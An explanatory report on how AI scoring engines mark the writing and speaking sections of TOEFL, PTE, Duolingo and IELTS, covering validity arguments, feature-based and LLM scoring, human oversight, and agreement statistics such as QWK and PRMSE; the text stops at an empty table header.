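# Judging AI-Scored English Tests for University Admission and Immigration: The Evidence on Validity and Fairness

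## The tests, what depends on them, and what a valid score is

Universities that teach in English, and governments that grant visas, often require people who grew up speaking another language to prove their English. Most applicants do so with a standardised test of reading, listening, writing and speaking. These tests are high-stakes, meaning that the result decides something important, such as a university place or a visa. For most of their history, trained people marked the essays and speech. On several of the biggest tests, software called a scoring engine now does most of that work, and the score it assigns to a written or spoken answer can determine whether an applicant reaches the required minimum.

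### Four tests and who uses them

ETS, a non-profit testing organisation in the United States, launched the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) in 1964 and its internet version, TOEFL iBT, in 2005. The current version, introduced on 21 January 2026, added new tasks and replaced the 0–120 scale with bands from 1 to 6 in half-point steps. People can take it at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. More than 13,000 institutions in over 160 countries accept it, according to ETS's *Understanding TOEFL Scores*, and each sets its own requirement.

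Institutions mainly use TOEFL scores to make yes-or-no decisions (Papageorgiou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A banded score scale for the TOEFL iBT test*). A programme sets a minimum and checks whether the applicant reaches it. Scoring far above the minimum typically earns no extra credit.

Pearson, a British education company, runs the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic), which takes about two hours at a test centre and is scored from 10 to 90. Undergraduate degrees typically require a score between 51 and 60, and postgraduate degrees between 57 and 67, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*. Applicants for Australian and New Zealand visas can have their scores sent directly to the immigration authority. A separate edition, PTE Academic UKVI, is used for British visa applications.

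The company behind the Duolingo language-learning app launched the Duolingo English Test in 2016. It lasts about an hour, and people take it online at any time of day rather than at a test centre. Scores run from 10 to 160. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) report in *Duolingo English Test* that over 5,900 academic programmes in more than 100 countries accept the test. The International English Language Testing System (IELTS) is a joint product of the British Council, IDP and Cambridge University Press & Assessment. Its band scores go up to 9, and universities and immigration authorities use it widely.

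Visa rules are narrower than university rules. *Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)* (2020, updated June 2026), from UK Visas and Immigration, lists approved tests that include a British-visa edition of IELTS and two Pearson tests, but not TOEFL or Duolingo. Applicants must sit the test at an approved location. Routes such as Student and Skilled Worker require all four skills, while citizenship, settlement and partner applications require only speaking and listening. *What Is the TOEFL Exam?*, by the preparation company Gabble, relays a statement from ETS that Australian visa applicants can use only TOEFL results from before 21 January 2026 or a separate TOEFL iBT Australia test. If that second-hand account is right, the new version of TOEFL can be used for university admission but not for an Australian visa.

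*English test options ‘confusing’ international students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the UK Council for International Student Affairs found "considerable uncertainty" among applicants about which tests qualify.

### Who or what marks the answers

Computers mark parts of all four tests, in two ways. For a multiple-choice question, the program compares the answer with a key that people wrote in advance. This matching can go wrong, as a marking failure at IELTS showed, but it involves no judgement about quality. An essay has no key, so a scoring engine has to estimate how good the English is, usually by imitating scores that people gave to earlier answers. Evidence that would justify trust in an answer key therefore does little to justify trust in a scoring engine.

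The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Test | Reading and listening | Writing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT (January 2026 version) | Software matches answers to a key | Software matches 10 sentence-building answers to a key; an engine scores the email and the discussion post, with people scoring answers the engine cannot handle | An engine scores all 11 answers, with the same human back-up |
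| PTE Academic (scoring since August 2025) | Software applies fixed rules to closed questions; some speaking and writing tasks also count towards these scores | An engine scores every answer; people also check the content of essays and summaries, and two further qualities of essays | An engine scores every answer; people also check content in four question types; the engine alone scores pronunciation and fluency |
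| Duolingo English Test | Software scores the answers, mostly with a statistical model that allows for question difficulty | An engine scores the open-ended answers | An engine scores the open-ended answers |
| IELTS | For on-screen tests, software matches answers to a key | Examiners rate the answers | Examiners rate a live interview |

On TOEFL, the scoring engine's judgement accounts for half of the 20 raw points in Writing and all 55 in Speaking. It is unclear how often people also mark those answers, because ETS's accounts differ. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), the engine scores the answers, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it. In *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, Manna, Li and colleagues (2025) write that human raters step in when the engine's confidence is low and regularly review a random sample, but also that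 more than one rater scores each test-taker's responses.

Gün Alayafı, Ertuğan and Demirdirek, three staff members at Sabancı University in Istanbul, asked ETS about human review. Their report, *2026 TOEFL iBT*, says that ETS representatives told them in November 2025 that not every response will necessarily get it, and that ETS does not disclose the proportion that does. Most likely, the engine scores every response and people review only some. The line about several raters per person may date from earlier versions of the test.

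Seven of PTE's 22 question types receive what Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* calls double marking, in which the engine and a person both score the content and a second person decides if they differ. Based on the weights in Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, these seven types make up about 54% of the overall score. People check less than that, because the engine alone marks pronunciation and fluency in the speaking tasks. The human check can still affect the rest of an answer's score, because an answer that scores zero for content earns no marks for anything else.

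At Duolingo, people rate samples of answers to evaluate the company's scoring engines, and they review test sessions for cheating, but they do not set individual language scores.

### Four terms

A construct is the ability a test claims to measure, here the ability to use English for study, work or daily life. A spelling bee and a job interview both involve English, but they measure different constructs. Constructs can also differ among the four tests. Manna and colleagues define TOEFL's construct as a hybrid of foundational skills, such as vocabulary and word order, and the ability to communicate in academic and everyday situations. Pearson warns in its table of equivalent PTE and IELTS scores that the two tests do not measure exactly the same construct.

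Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without naming the use. The new TOEFL bands, for example, may work well for deciding whether an applicant has enough English to start a degree, but poorly for ranking two applicants who both have enough. Papageorgiou and colleagues concede that a finer scale might be more helpful for ranking. The classic definition, from the psychologist Samuel Messick in 1989, treats validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of scores. In *Test Score Interpretation and Use*, Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson took that definition as the aim of an earlier TOEFL redesign.

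Reliability is how consistent scores would be if the person retook the test or someone marked it again, on a scale from 0 to 1. Manna and colleagues put it at 0.90 for the overall TOEFL score. They also report a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 0.32 of a band, which is the typical distance between a reported score and the person's average over many sittings. If an applicant scores 4.0 and the university requires 4.5, the range within two SEMs of the applicant's score is about 3.4 to 4.6, so their long-run average could well meet the requirement.

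Duolingo's figure is higher, at 0.96, but the two figures were calculated differently, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Naismith and colleagues compared the scores of people who took the test twice within seven days, and weighted that group to resemble first-time takers. ETS estimated its figure from how consistently people answered within one form of the test in a field trial. Estimates based on a single sitting tend to be too high because they don't capture how much a bad night's sleep or a noisy room would change the result.

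A test is fair if its scores are equally valid for all test takers, whatever their nationality, age, gender or first language (L1). A difference in average scores between two groups does not prove unfairness, since one group may have had more English lessons. The test would be unfair if two people spoke equally clear English and the scoring engine gave one of them a lower mark because it processed that person's accent poorly.

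### The validity argument

Evidence about a test comes in many kinds, and a pile of favourable statistics can hide the absence of the one that matters. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a remedy, which Chapelle (2012), in *Validity argument for language assessment*, reduces to two steps: state in detail what the scores should mean and what people will use them for, then judge how plausible that whole account is. Carol Chapelle, an applied linguist, worked the idea out for TOEFL with Mary Enright and Joan Jamieson between 2000 and 2007, an experience they examine in *Does an argument-based approach to validity make a difference?* by Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson. ETS still organises its TOEFL research this way. The argument runs through six linked claims, each of which relies on the ones before it:

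1. The tasks reflect real language use (ETS calls this step domain definition). Support comes from studies of what students need to read, write and say, and from whether teachers and students recognise the tasks as relevant.
2. The marks reflect the intended abilities (evaluation). Here the evidence includes consistent human raters, engine scores close to human ones, and marking free of bias.
3. The person would get much the same score on another version of the test or from another rater (generalisation). Reliability studies address this, as do the statistical adjustments that make an easy version and a hard one comparable.
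4. The scores come from ability in English and not from something else (explanation). Researchers can study how people go about the tasks, or check whether scores line up with other language tests.
5. The ability that the test captures accounts for how well people use English at university or in daily life (extrapolation). Grades, coursework and teachers' judgements are the usual comparisons.
6. The scores are useful for the decision (utilisation). Admissions staff have to understand them, and the decisions that follow have to be sound.

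For every claim, the researchers state supporting claims and gather evidence for them. They must also consider rebuttals, which are rival explanations that would refute the claim if true.

The claims can conflict. ETS and Duolingo both use some tasks that make scores more consistent but resemble real use of English less. In seven of the 11 TOEFL speaking answers, test takers repeat a sentence they have just heard, which few students ever do in a seminar. Manna and colleagues justify such tasks as quick, reliable indicators of general proficiency. Gün Alayafı and colleagues heard ETS cite the task's high reliability while teachers in the audience raised doubts about it. Naismith and colleagues describe Duolingo's vocabulary task, in which people decide whether a word is real, as less authentic, and say the test mixes such tasks with realistic ones to measure efficiently.

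A test can also do well on the early claims and fail a later one. One sample task in ETS's *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview* (2025) is to write an email to the editor of a poetry magazine, praising the magazine, describing a problem with the submission form, and asking whether the poems arrived. Students write messages like that, so the task reflects real use.

Suppose an applicant has memorised a template, a reusable answer that needs only a few words from the question. The applicant adds "poetry magazine" and "submission form" to a memorised polite opening, complaint and closing request. The engine may give the email a high mark, and a human rater who sees only the finished text may agree. The template works again on the next version of the test, so the score is also consistent. But the mark reflects memory more than the ability to write, so the claim that scores come from English ability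 fails. Every claim that depends on it fails too, including the prediction that this applicant can write to a supervisor about a problem no template covers. Neither good agreement with human raters nor a high reliability figure would have revealed this.

Manna and colleagues report that, while developing the 2026 TOEFL, ETS addressed mainly the first two claims and planned to study the other four once people were taking the test. The gap is a little smaller than this suggests, because the design draws on tasks from an earlier test, TOEFL Essentials, and the field trial supplied the reliability figures. But universities that accepted the new scores in January 2026 did so before ETS could know how the first test-takers would do on their courses. ETS also writes the argument for its own product, and its staff carry out the formal peer review of its research reports.

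Each kind of check on a test provides evidence about particular claims. Examining how an engine computes a score and comparing its marks with human ratings help show whether the marks reflect the intended abilities. Asking which abilities the score leaves out tests two claims, that the tasks reflect real use and that the scores come from English ability. Attempts to raise scores without better English, such as using templates, test the second claim directly. Comparisons with other tests also provide evidence about it, while comparisons with later grades help show whether the score carries over to university life. Differences between groups can undermine any of the six claims, though they appear first in the marking. Looking for wrong results in live use shows whether the marking and consistency seen in trials hold up in daily operation. How an institution sets its pass mark, the lowest score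 it accepts, matters for the last claim, that the scores are useful for the decision.

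## How a machine scores an essay or a spoken answer

A scoring engine's mark is a prediction of the mark a trained person would give. The software measures properties of the answer, known as features, such as the number of grammatical errors or the speaking rate. A statistical model then turns those measurements into a score, using a formula learned from answers that people have rated. The test companies describe many of their features publicly but keep the formulas private.

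### An essay, from text to score

A person rating the TOEFL email to the poetry magazine would follow a rubric, which describes what an answer looks like at each level from 0 to 5. Manna and colleagues break the rubrics for TOEFL's writing and speaking tasks into areas and give examples of the features that represent each area.

| Area of the rubric | Examples of features | TOEFL tasks |
|---|---|---|
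| Content | Number of sentences, discourse coherence, similarity to the question | Email, discussion post |
| Variety of grammar and words | Sentence variety, word frequency, correct word combinations | Email, discussion post |
| Social conventions | Signs of politeness, such as hedge words and modal verbs | Email |
| Accuracy | Grammatical errors, wrong words, spelling and punctuation mistakes | Email |
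| Fluency | Speaking rate, number of words between pauses, pauses, hesitations | Repeated sentences, interview |
| Intelligibility | Correct pronunciation, natural rhythm and stress | Repeated sentences, interview |
| Repeat accuracy | Correctly repeated words, similarity to the original sentence | Repeated sentences |
| Vocabulary and grammar | Range of words, use of less common words, grammatical accuracy | Interview |
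| Organisation | Discourse coherence, connecting words | Interview |

These are examples, so the absence of the discussion post from the accuracy row does not prove that the engine ignores mistakes there.

The engine first extracts the features. Sentences are easy to count, but grammatical errors are harder because the software has to analyse each sentence and can miss a mistake or flag correct English. The engine also counts hedge words such as "perhaps", which soften a request, and measures the email's similarity to the question, which shows whether they share subject matter. Each feature is an indirect sign of what raters look for. Raters judge whether a complaint is polite, for example, and the engine approximates this by counting words that polite complaints tend to contain.

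The engine then combines the features. ETS uses supervised learning, in which an algorithm finds the combination of features that best reproduces the scores people gave to many answers. If the raters tended to reward long answers, the engine will too. This is one reason ETS makes raters pass a certification test, and then a further check at the start of every rating session.

In the simplest kind of model, the software first expresses each measurement as a distance from the average, in standard deviations:

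z = (measurement − average) ÷ standard deviation

It then multiplies each distance by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted score = starting value + (weight₁ × z₁) + (weight₂ × z₂) + (weight₃ × z₃)

ETS does not publish its weights or the type of model it now uses, so the example below is invented. It uses three of the published features and starts from 3.0, the average human rating. Answer A is a long email with many mistakes, and answer B is short and accurate.

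| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Weight | Answer A | Effect on A | Answer B | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 (2) | +0.5 | 10 | +0.5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Grammatical errors | 4 (2) | −0.6 | 6 | −0.6 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Hedge words | 2 (1) | +0.2 | 3 | +0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Predicted score** | | | | **3.1** | | **3.1** |

Both emails score 3.1, for opposite reasons. Correcting two errors in A would raise its score to 3.7. Adding two error-free sentences instead would raise it to 3.6, whether or not they contributed anything useful. The writer of B could reach 3.5 just by adding two hedge words.

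A feature's weight shows how it relates to human ratings, not how much it matters to good writing. For example, longer answers may earn higher ratings because stronger writers produce more text in the time allowed. A model with these three features would give the same score to any two emails with the same measurements, even if one never asked whether the poems had arrived. Real engines use many more features, which makes such ties rarer, but their scores still depend only on the features they measure.

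The last step converts the result to the reported scale. On TOEFL, the email and the discussion post each contribute up to 5 points to the Writing total of 20, and ETS converts that total to a band using weighted equipercentile linking. Roughly, if 60% of comparable test-takers score 13 or less on a new version of the test, and 60% score 14 or less on an older one, then 13 on the new version earns the same band as 14 on the old. This corrects for small differences in difficulty between versions, but not for an engine's misjudgment of a particular person's email.

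There are 11 possible bands, so half a band in Writing corresponds on average to about two raw points. If the engine marked both of a person's answers one point too low, it could lower their Writing score by half a band. The overall score is the average of the four sections, so it would fall by an eighth of a band before rounding.

### Speech adds a step that can go wrong

Before an engine can score the vocabulary or grammar of a spoken answer, a speech recogniser has to turn the recording into a transcript, marking when each word starts and ends. In *Automated Scoring of English Language Skills*, a presentation for Pearson, Suzuki (2018) divides a recogniser into three parts: an acoustic model of the sounds of English, a pronunciation dictionary, and a language model of which words tend to follow each other. People prepare the training data by transcribing recordings word for word, including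 half-finished words and restarts.

Some features come from the transcript, such as the range of vocabulary, and others from the sound and timing, such as pauses and rhythm. The commercial engines are proprietary, but Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, sets out every step of a small fluency scorer. The recogniser supplies the words, their timings and its confidence in each word. Any silence of at least 250 milliseconds counts as a pause. The program then calculates five features:

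- the share of the time that is silent
- the average number of words between pauses
- words per second, with pauses included
- how often long pauses occur
- the recogniser's confidence, as a stand-in for how intelligible the speaker is

It converts each feature to standard deviations from the average, as in the email example. It then reverses the sign of the two pause measures, because higher values are worse, and averages all five features. Uehara chose the signs in advance, based on earlier research, and did not fit any weights to human ratings. ETS's SpeechRater, one of the first speech engines in operational use, also added up interpretable features in a linear model.

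A recognition error can affect several features at once. If a speaker says 12 words in six seconds, with a single one-second pause in the middle, the program measures 2.0 words per second, six words between pauses and 17% silence. If the recogniser misses a mumbled 0.4-second word in the middle of the second half, the gap is long enough to count as a pause. The program then measures 1.8 words per second, 3.7 words between pauses and 23% silence. Three of the five features get worse, although the speaker was just as fluent.

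In tasks where people repeat a sentence, a recognition error can directly lower the score. Pearson's published criteria for PTE's Repeat Sentence task give 3 points for content if every word is present and in order, and 2 if at least half are. If the recogniser transcribed "rain" as "train" in one of Suzuki's example sentences, "it's supposed to rain tomorrow, isn't it", a perfect repetition would score 2 instead of 3 under those criteria. Human markers would not routinely catch the error, because Pearson does not include this task in its double marking. The actual loss may be smaller, since Suzuki shows that the engine feeds the number of errors into a statistical model that also accounts for the sentence's difficulty.

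Speech recognition is easier when the likely answers are known in advance. For a picture question, Suzuki shows a recogniser that matches speech against a small network of likely replies, such as "a goat", "a horse" or "I don't know", together with silences and filler sounds. Limiting the options reduces errors, but it could also lead the software to accept a likely word that the person pronounced badly.

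An interview has no expected sentence, so the effect of a transcription error is harder to predict. A wrongly transcribed word may look like a grammatical mistake, or it may be rarer than the word the speaker used and raise the vocabulary measure. Occasional errors should partly cancel out over several answers, but errors that recur because of a poor microphone or an accent the recogniser handles badly will not. The 55 raw points in TOEFL Speaking map onto 11 score levels half a band apart, about five points per level, so an engine that marked all 11 answers one point too low would lower the speaker's score by roughly a full band.

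### Duolingo's engines and Pearson's

Duolingo's approach is close to ETS's. The company has one engine for writing and one for speaking, with separate models for different tasks. Naismith and colleagues list four areas for writing: content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. Speaking adds fluency and pronunciation. They give one example of a feature for each:

- **Content:** how similar the answer is to the question, after software has turned both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
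- **Coherence:** a rating from 0 to 6, which a language model predicts after training on experts' ratings.
- **Vocabulary:** the share of words at an advanced level, meaning C1 or above on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a six-level scale from A1 to C2.
- **Grammar:** how deeply phrases and clauses sit inside one another in each sentence, on average.
- **Fluency:** words per second.
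- **Pronunciation:** the recogniser's confidence in its own transcription.

These measures can be indirect. The pronunciation feature, for example, depends on the speech recogniser's confidence score. Clear speech should raise that score, but so should a quiet room and a good microphone, and people take this test at home.

Duolingo scores its simulated conversation slightly differently. Each question has a list of key points, and the engine measures how many the answer covers. The questions depend on the person's earlier answers, so the scoring also adjusts for differences in difficulty. The Writing subscore is a weighted average of the engine's grades and makes up a quarter of the overall score.

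Duolingo's documents conflict on how similar its engines are to human raters. Naismith and colleagues argue that the engines must be scoring the same qualities as people, and weighting them equally, because they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) says that the AI does not judge answers the way a human rater does, and that its features act as "clues" to ability. The guide's account is more accurate, because agreement alone doesn't show which qualities produced the scores. In the email example, an engine could match a rater's scores closely by counting sentences, provided that better writers usually wrote longer emails.

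Pearson's essay engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, relies more on direct comparison with earlier answers. According to a Pearson white paper (2019), the engine compares a new essay with a large set of essays that people have scored, and bases the content score partly on the scores of the most similar ones. It rates grammar, structure and other qualities by a similar comparison. Two people rated each of the more than 50,000 essays and summaries in the original training data, and a third rated those on which they disagreed.

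The engine judges similarity with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which learns from a large body of text which words occur in similar contexts. Suzuki compares a sentence about a team of doctors performing surgery with one about several physicians taking part in an operation. The sentences share no key words, so a keyword match gives them a similarity of 0, but LSA gives 0.73. In its standard form, LSA ignores word order, so it can't tell "the editor thanked the poet" from "the poet thanked the editor". Pearson therefore overstates what LSA does when it says the method lets the engine understand meaning much as a person does.

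This method needs rated answers to every question. In slides from 2012, de Jong put the number at 200 to 500 per question. According to Pearson's current guide, people still rate responses to every speaking and writing question to train the engine. Scoring also follows fixed rules. For example, an essay of fewer than 120 words gets no marks, however good it is.

For speech, Pearson's engine collects hundreds of measurements, including pace, rhythm, intonation and the power of the voice. ETS and Duolingo present their features under headings from the rubric. Pearson says that nobody needs to specify which features matter, because a statistical procedure uses human scores to select and weight them. The original training set contained nearly 400,000 spoken answers. Suzuki shows that, for fluency, the engine measures the silence before the person starts speaking and compares the lengths of sounds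 and pauses with those of native speakers.

Choosing scoring features from the data can uncover useful signals that no expert would have listed, but it also makes the score harder to defend. If louder speakers in the training data happened to get higher ratings, the procedure could give weight to loudness. Pearson's white paper does not list the weights, so an admissions office can't check whether that happened.

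### When a large language model does the scoring

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. It can score an essay when given only the essay, the rubric and a request for a mark. Developers can also train it further on answers that people have rated, which is closer to the supervised learning used in the older engines.

An LLM can respond to things that a count of sentences or hedge words would miss, such as whether the email asked if the poems had arrived. A developer could also try it on a new question before anyone had rated answers to it, but would still need human ratings to find out whether its scores were any good.

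However, nobody can break down an LLM's score as the table does for emails A and B. An LLM will explain its mark if asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the mark. Scores can also shift when the developer changes the instructions or moves to a new model.

Uehara gave an LLM transcripts of 130 recordings of learners from ten Asian language backgrounds, with information about pauses, and asked for a single fluency score for each recording. About 80 trained people also rated each one. The LLM's scores were coarse, with many speakers tied on the same mark, but combining them with the timing features predicted the human ratings better than the timing features did alone.

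Uehara also varied how the instructions presented the pauses. One version gave summary statistics, another marked each pause where it occurred in the transcript, and a third also told the model to treat pauses in the middle of a clause, before uncommon words, as more serious. Neither of the more detailed versions did reliably better than the summary statistics. The experiment used one LLM and 130 recordings, so it could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a text-based model needs measurements of the sound to judge fluency.

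Some newer models take in audio directly. Uehara cites work on one of them, Qwen2-Audio, whose fluency scores were almost unrelated to human ratings before extra training but close to them afterwards. Later models may score better without extra training, but a test company would still have to check their scores against human ratings.

Duolingo uses a language model for one part of the scoring, rating coherence, and feeds that rating into its scoring model with the other features. Someone at Duolingo could therefore work out how far a coherence rating of 3 lowered a person's score, but would have more trouble explaining why the rating was 3. Neither Manna and colleagues nor Naismith and colleagues describe an LLM that assigns the whole score.

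### Adding people to the engine

The companies combine people with engines in several ways, and the choice determines which mistakes anyone has a chance to correct.

In the most thorough arrangement, a person and an engine both score every answer. TOEFL used to work this way. TOEFL Resources, a blog about the test, quotes an ETS announcement that from August 2019 one person and SpeechRater, instead of two people, would rate every speaking answer. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes the same approach for every response, with a second person brought in if the first disagrees with the AI. With this arrangement, an engine's mistake changes the result only if the human rater makes a similar one, or if the disagreement is too small to trigger another review.

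PTE now uses human scoring for part of the score, the content of answers to seven question types. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how Pearson first introduced it for two speaking tasks. The human check is not fully independent. In the design the paper describes, the rater sees a label from the software showing how strongly the answer resembles a memorised template, which may influence the rating.

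In a cheaper arrangement, the engine produces a measure of confidence with each score, and only answers below some threshold go to a person. Pearson gives the example of recordings that are too quiet or unclear. This works well for unusual answers, but it misses an ordinary-looking answer that gets the wrong score, such as a fluent reply to a different question, unless a separate check catches it. A lower threshold saves money but lets more doubtful scores through.

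People can also monitor an engine by checking a random sample of its scores. Suppose an engine badly misjudges 100 answers out of 10,000, and people review 5% of the 10,000. On average, they will see five of the 100 mistakes. That may be enough to show that the engine has a problem, especially if the same kind of mistake keeps turning up, but it leaves the other 95 people with the wrong score.

At Duolingo, proctors, who review test sessions, help decide whether an answer should count. According to Duolingo, software flags off-topic or meaningless answers for them, and they check every spoken answer for a good-faith effort. These checks could catch someone reading out nonsense, but they would not help a person who answered properly and got too low a mark for grammar.

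In the 2026 TOEFL, people score the answers that the engine scores with low confidence, plus a random sample. Manna and colleagues do not give the confidence threshold, the share of answers that falls below it or the size of the sample, so a university can't estimate how often a person has reviewed an applicant's answers. They also don't explain whether a reviewer's score replaces the engine's when the two differ.

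The manual's line about more than one rater per test-taker may only mean that, when people do the rating, ETS divides each person's answers among several raters, as Pearson does. Other ETS statements do not clear this up. TOEFL Resources once found an ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample, but then added that reliable sources had reported no change to the process. In *Trust as a Product Feature*, Jackson (2026), ETS's head of AI products, writes that people alone score some ETS tests, AI alone scores others, and some use both, but does not say which group includes TOEFL.

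TOEFL test-takers can also pay to have human scoring specialists review their Speaking or Writing answers up to 30 days after the test, according to ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin*. The review can raise or lower the score. Test-takers who have already asked ETS to send their scores to an institution cannot request a review.

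## Comparing machine scores with human ratings

The obvious way to check a scoring engine is to have people mark some of the same answers and compare the scores. ETS, Duolingo and Pearson have all published such comparisons. Most of their figures lie between 0.84 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But each company measured something slightly different, and an engine can have a high figure and still give many wrong scores.

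### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and an engine each score the same eight emails from 0 to 5.

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Engine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the machine and the human rater give the same score. Here it is four out of eight, or 50%. This is easy to understand, but it treats a one-point gap the same as a four-point gap. It also doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two markers who gave nearly everyone a 3 would often agree, even if neither could tell good emails from bad ones.

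Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Each email has two differences: the person's score minus the person's average, and the engine's score minus the engine's average. Multiplying the two differences for each email and adding the products gives 7. The squared differences add up to 12 for the person and 5.5 for the engine. The correlation is 7 divided by the square root of 12 × 5.5, which is 0.86.

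Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how close the scores are, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the paired scores) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The textbook formula for the same calculation is QWK = 1 − ΣwO ÷ ΣwE, with both sums taken over every combination of a human score i and a machine score j. O is the share of answers with that combination, E is the share expected by chance, and the weight w is (i − j)². In the example, the human and machine scores differ by one point on four of the eight emails and match on the rest, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives 64 pairs with an average squared gap of 2.25, which is the gap expected by chance. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.25, or 0.78.

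The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine scores higher or lower than human raters on average. It is the gap between the two averages divided by a standard deviation. Here, dividing the gap of 0.25 by the human scores' standard deviation of 1.22 gives an SMD of 0.20.

These statistics can lead to very different conclusions about the same engine. If another engine scored each of the eight emails exactly one point lower than the person did, the correlation would be 1.0 and QWK a respectable 0.75, even though none of the scores would match. Only the exact agreement of 0% and the SMD of −0.82 would reveal the problem.

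### The usual thresholds

Test developers commonly judge engines by guidelines that three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), proposed:

- QWK and correlation between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between engine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The SMD should be no larger than 0.15 in either direction.

The 0.70 threshold is based on its square, 0.49, which means the engine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This is a modest requirement, since it leaves the other half unexplained. The rule about human agreement adds a standard that depends on how closely the human raters agree. If two people agree at 0.90, an engine at 0.75 fails even though it exceeds 0.70. The first engine in the example passes on QWK and correlation but fails on SMD because its scores are, on average, a fifth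 of a standard deviation too high.

The three researchers also asked developers to check the quality of the human scores first, identify kinds of answer that the engine cannot score, and simulate how replacing human scores with machine scores would change people's results. These steps take more work than calculating a correlation, but they are more directly relevant to whether an applicant gets the right result.

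Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring. But on Duolingo's test and in most of TOEFL's speaking and writing, the engine's score is usually the only one, so an engine that barely meets the thresholds would do more harm than it would alongside human raters.

### When the human ratings are unreliable

All of these thresholds treat the human score as correct. But raters can disagree, and some of the gap between an engine and a rater is the rater's error. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* that the usual statistics change with the quality of the human ratings, even if the engine stays the same. They recommended comparing the engine with an estimate of the true score, the average mark an answer would get from a very large panel of raters.

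The statistic they proposed is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine score and true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

Nobody observes the true score, but developers can estimate how far the engine's scores are from it if two people rate some of the answers. The differences between the two raters show how large their random error is, and subtracting that error from the gap between the engine and a single rater leaves the engine's own error. Suppose the average squared gap between the engine and a single rater is 0.40, rater error accounts for 0.15 of it, and the true scores have a variance of 1.25. The engine's average squared gap from the true score is then 0.25, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. This means the engine's squared error is 80% smaller than if everyone were given the average score.

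The correction can make an engine look better or worse. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, studied an English test for schoolchildren. On a question that asked children to describe a picture, two raters correlated at only 0.82, but the engine's estimated correlation with the true score was 0.99. An engine can therefore be better than its agreement with any one rater suggests. They also found a question on which the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would normally clear it for use, but its PRMSE was only 0.25.

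Calculating PRMSE requires a sample of answers with at least two human ratings each, and PRMSE has no widely accepted pass level. One possible standard comes from *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a study of generative AI for marking schoolwork, which treats an AI grader's scores as defensible if their PRMSE is high and comparable to a second human rater's.

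Another proposal keeps QWK but changes the target. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses the reliability of the ratings to calculate the highest QWK that a perfect engine could reach against averaged human scores, and the lower QWK that a single human rater would reach against the same scores. Agreement between two individual raters is usually lower than both, because averaging doesn't reduce either rater's errors. An engine can therefore exceed the agreement between two raters and still be less accurate than a single rater.

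How much this matters depends on how much raters disagree. In Uehara's fluency study, two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater's scores correlated with the group average at 0.62. The best automated method's scores correlated with the group average at 0.82, out of a possible 0.99. Uehara's method therefore predicted the group average better than most individual raters did, but individual raters predicted it poorly on this task.

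### TOEFL's figures

To evaluate the engines for the 2026 TOEFL, ETS had two people score a random sample of 1,914 writing answers and 1,521 speaking answers. Manna and colleagues report that in writing, the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the human ratings, and the two human ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other. In speaking, these correlations were 0.89 and 0.96.

ETS compared the engine with the average of two raters, but compared the raters with each other individually. Averaging two ratings cancels out some of the raters' random errors, so the engine had an easier target than either rater did. With that advantage, the engine appears slightly better than people at writing and 0.07 worse at speaking.

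A short calculation can put the figures on the same footing. Call the correlation between two raters ρ, and treat each rating as the true score plus a random error. Assume that the errors are equally large for both raters, independent of each other and unrelated to the engine's score. If the variance of a single rating is 1, then ρ of it comes from the true score and 1 − ρ from error. Averaging two ratings halves the error part, so the variance of the average is:

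ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

The engine varies with the true score in exactly the same way whether it faces one rating or two. Only the spread of the human scores changes, so:

correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

For writing, this gives 0.86 × √(1.85 ÷ 2), or about 0.83. For speaking, it gives 0.89 × √(1.96 ÷ 2), or about 0.88. The same assumptions yield the other comparisons in the table, including how closely a single rater would agree with the more reliable human ratings used to evaluate the engine.

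| Comparison | Writing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
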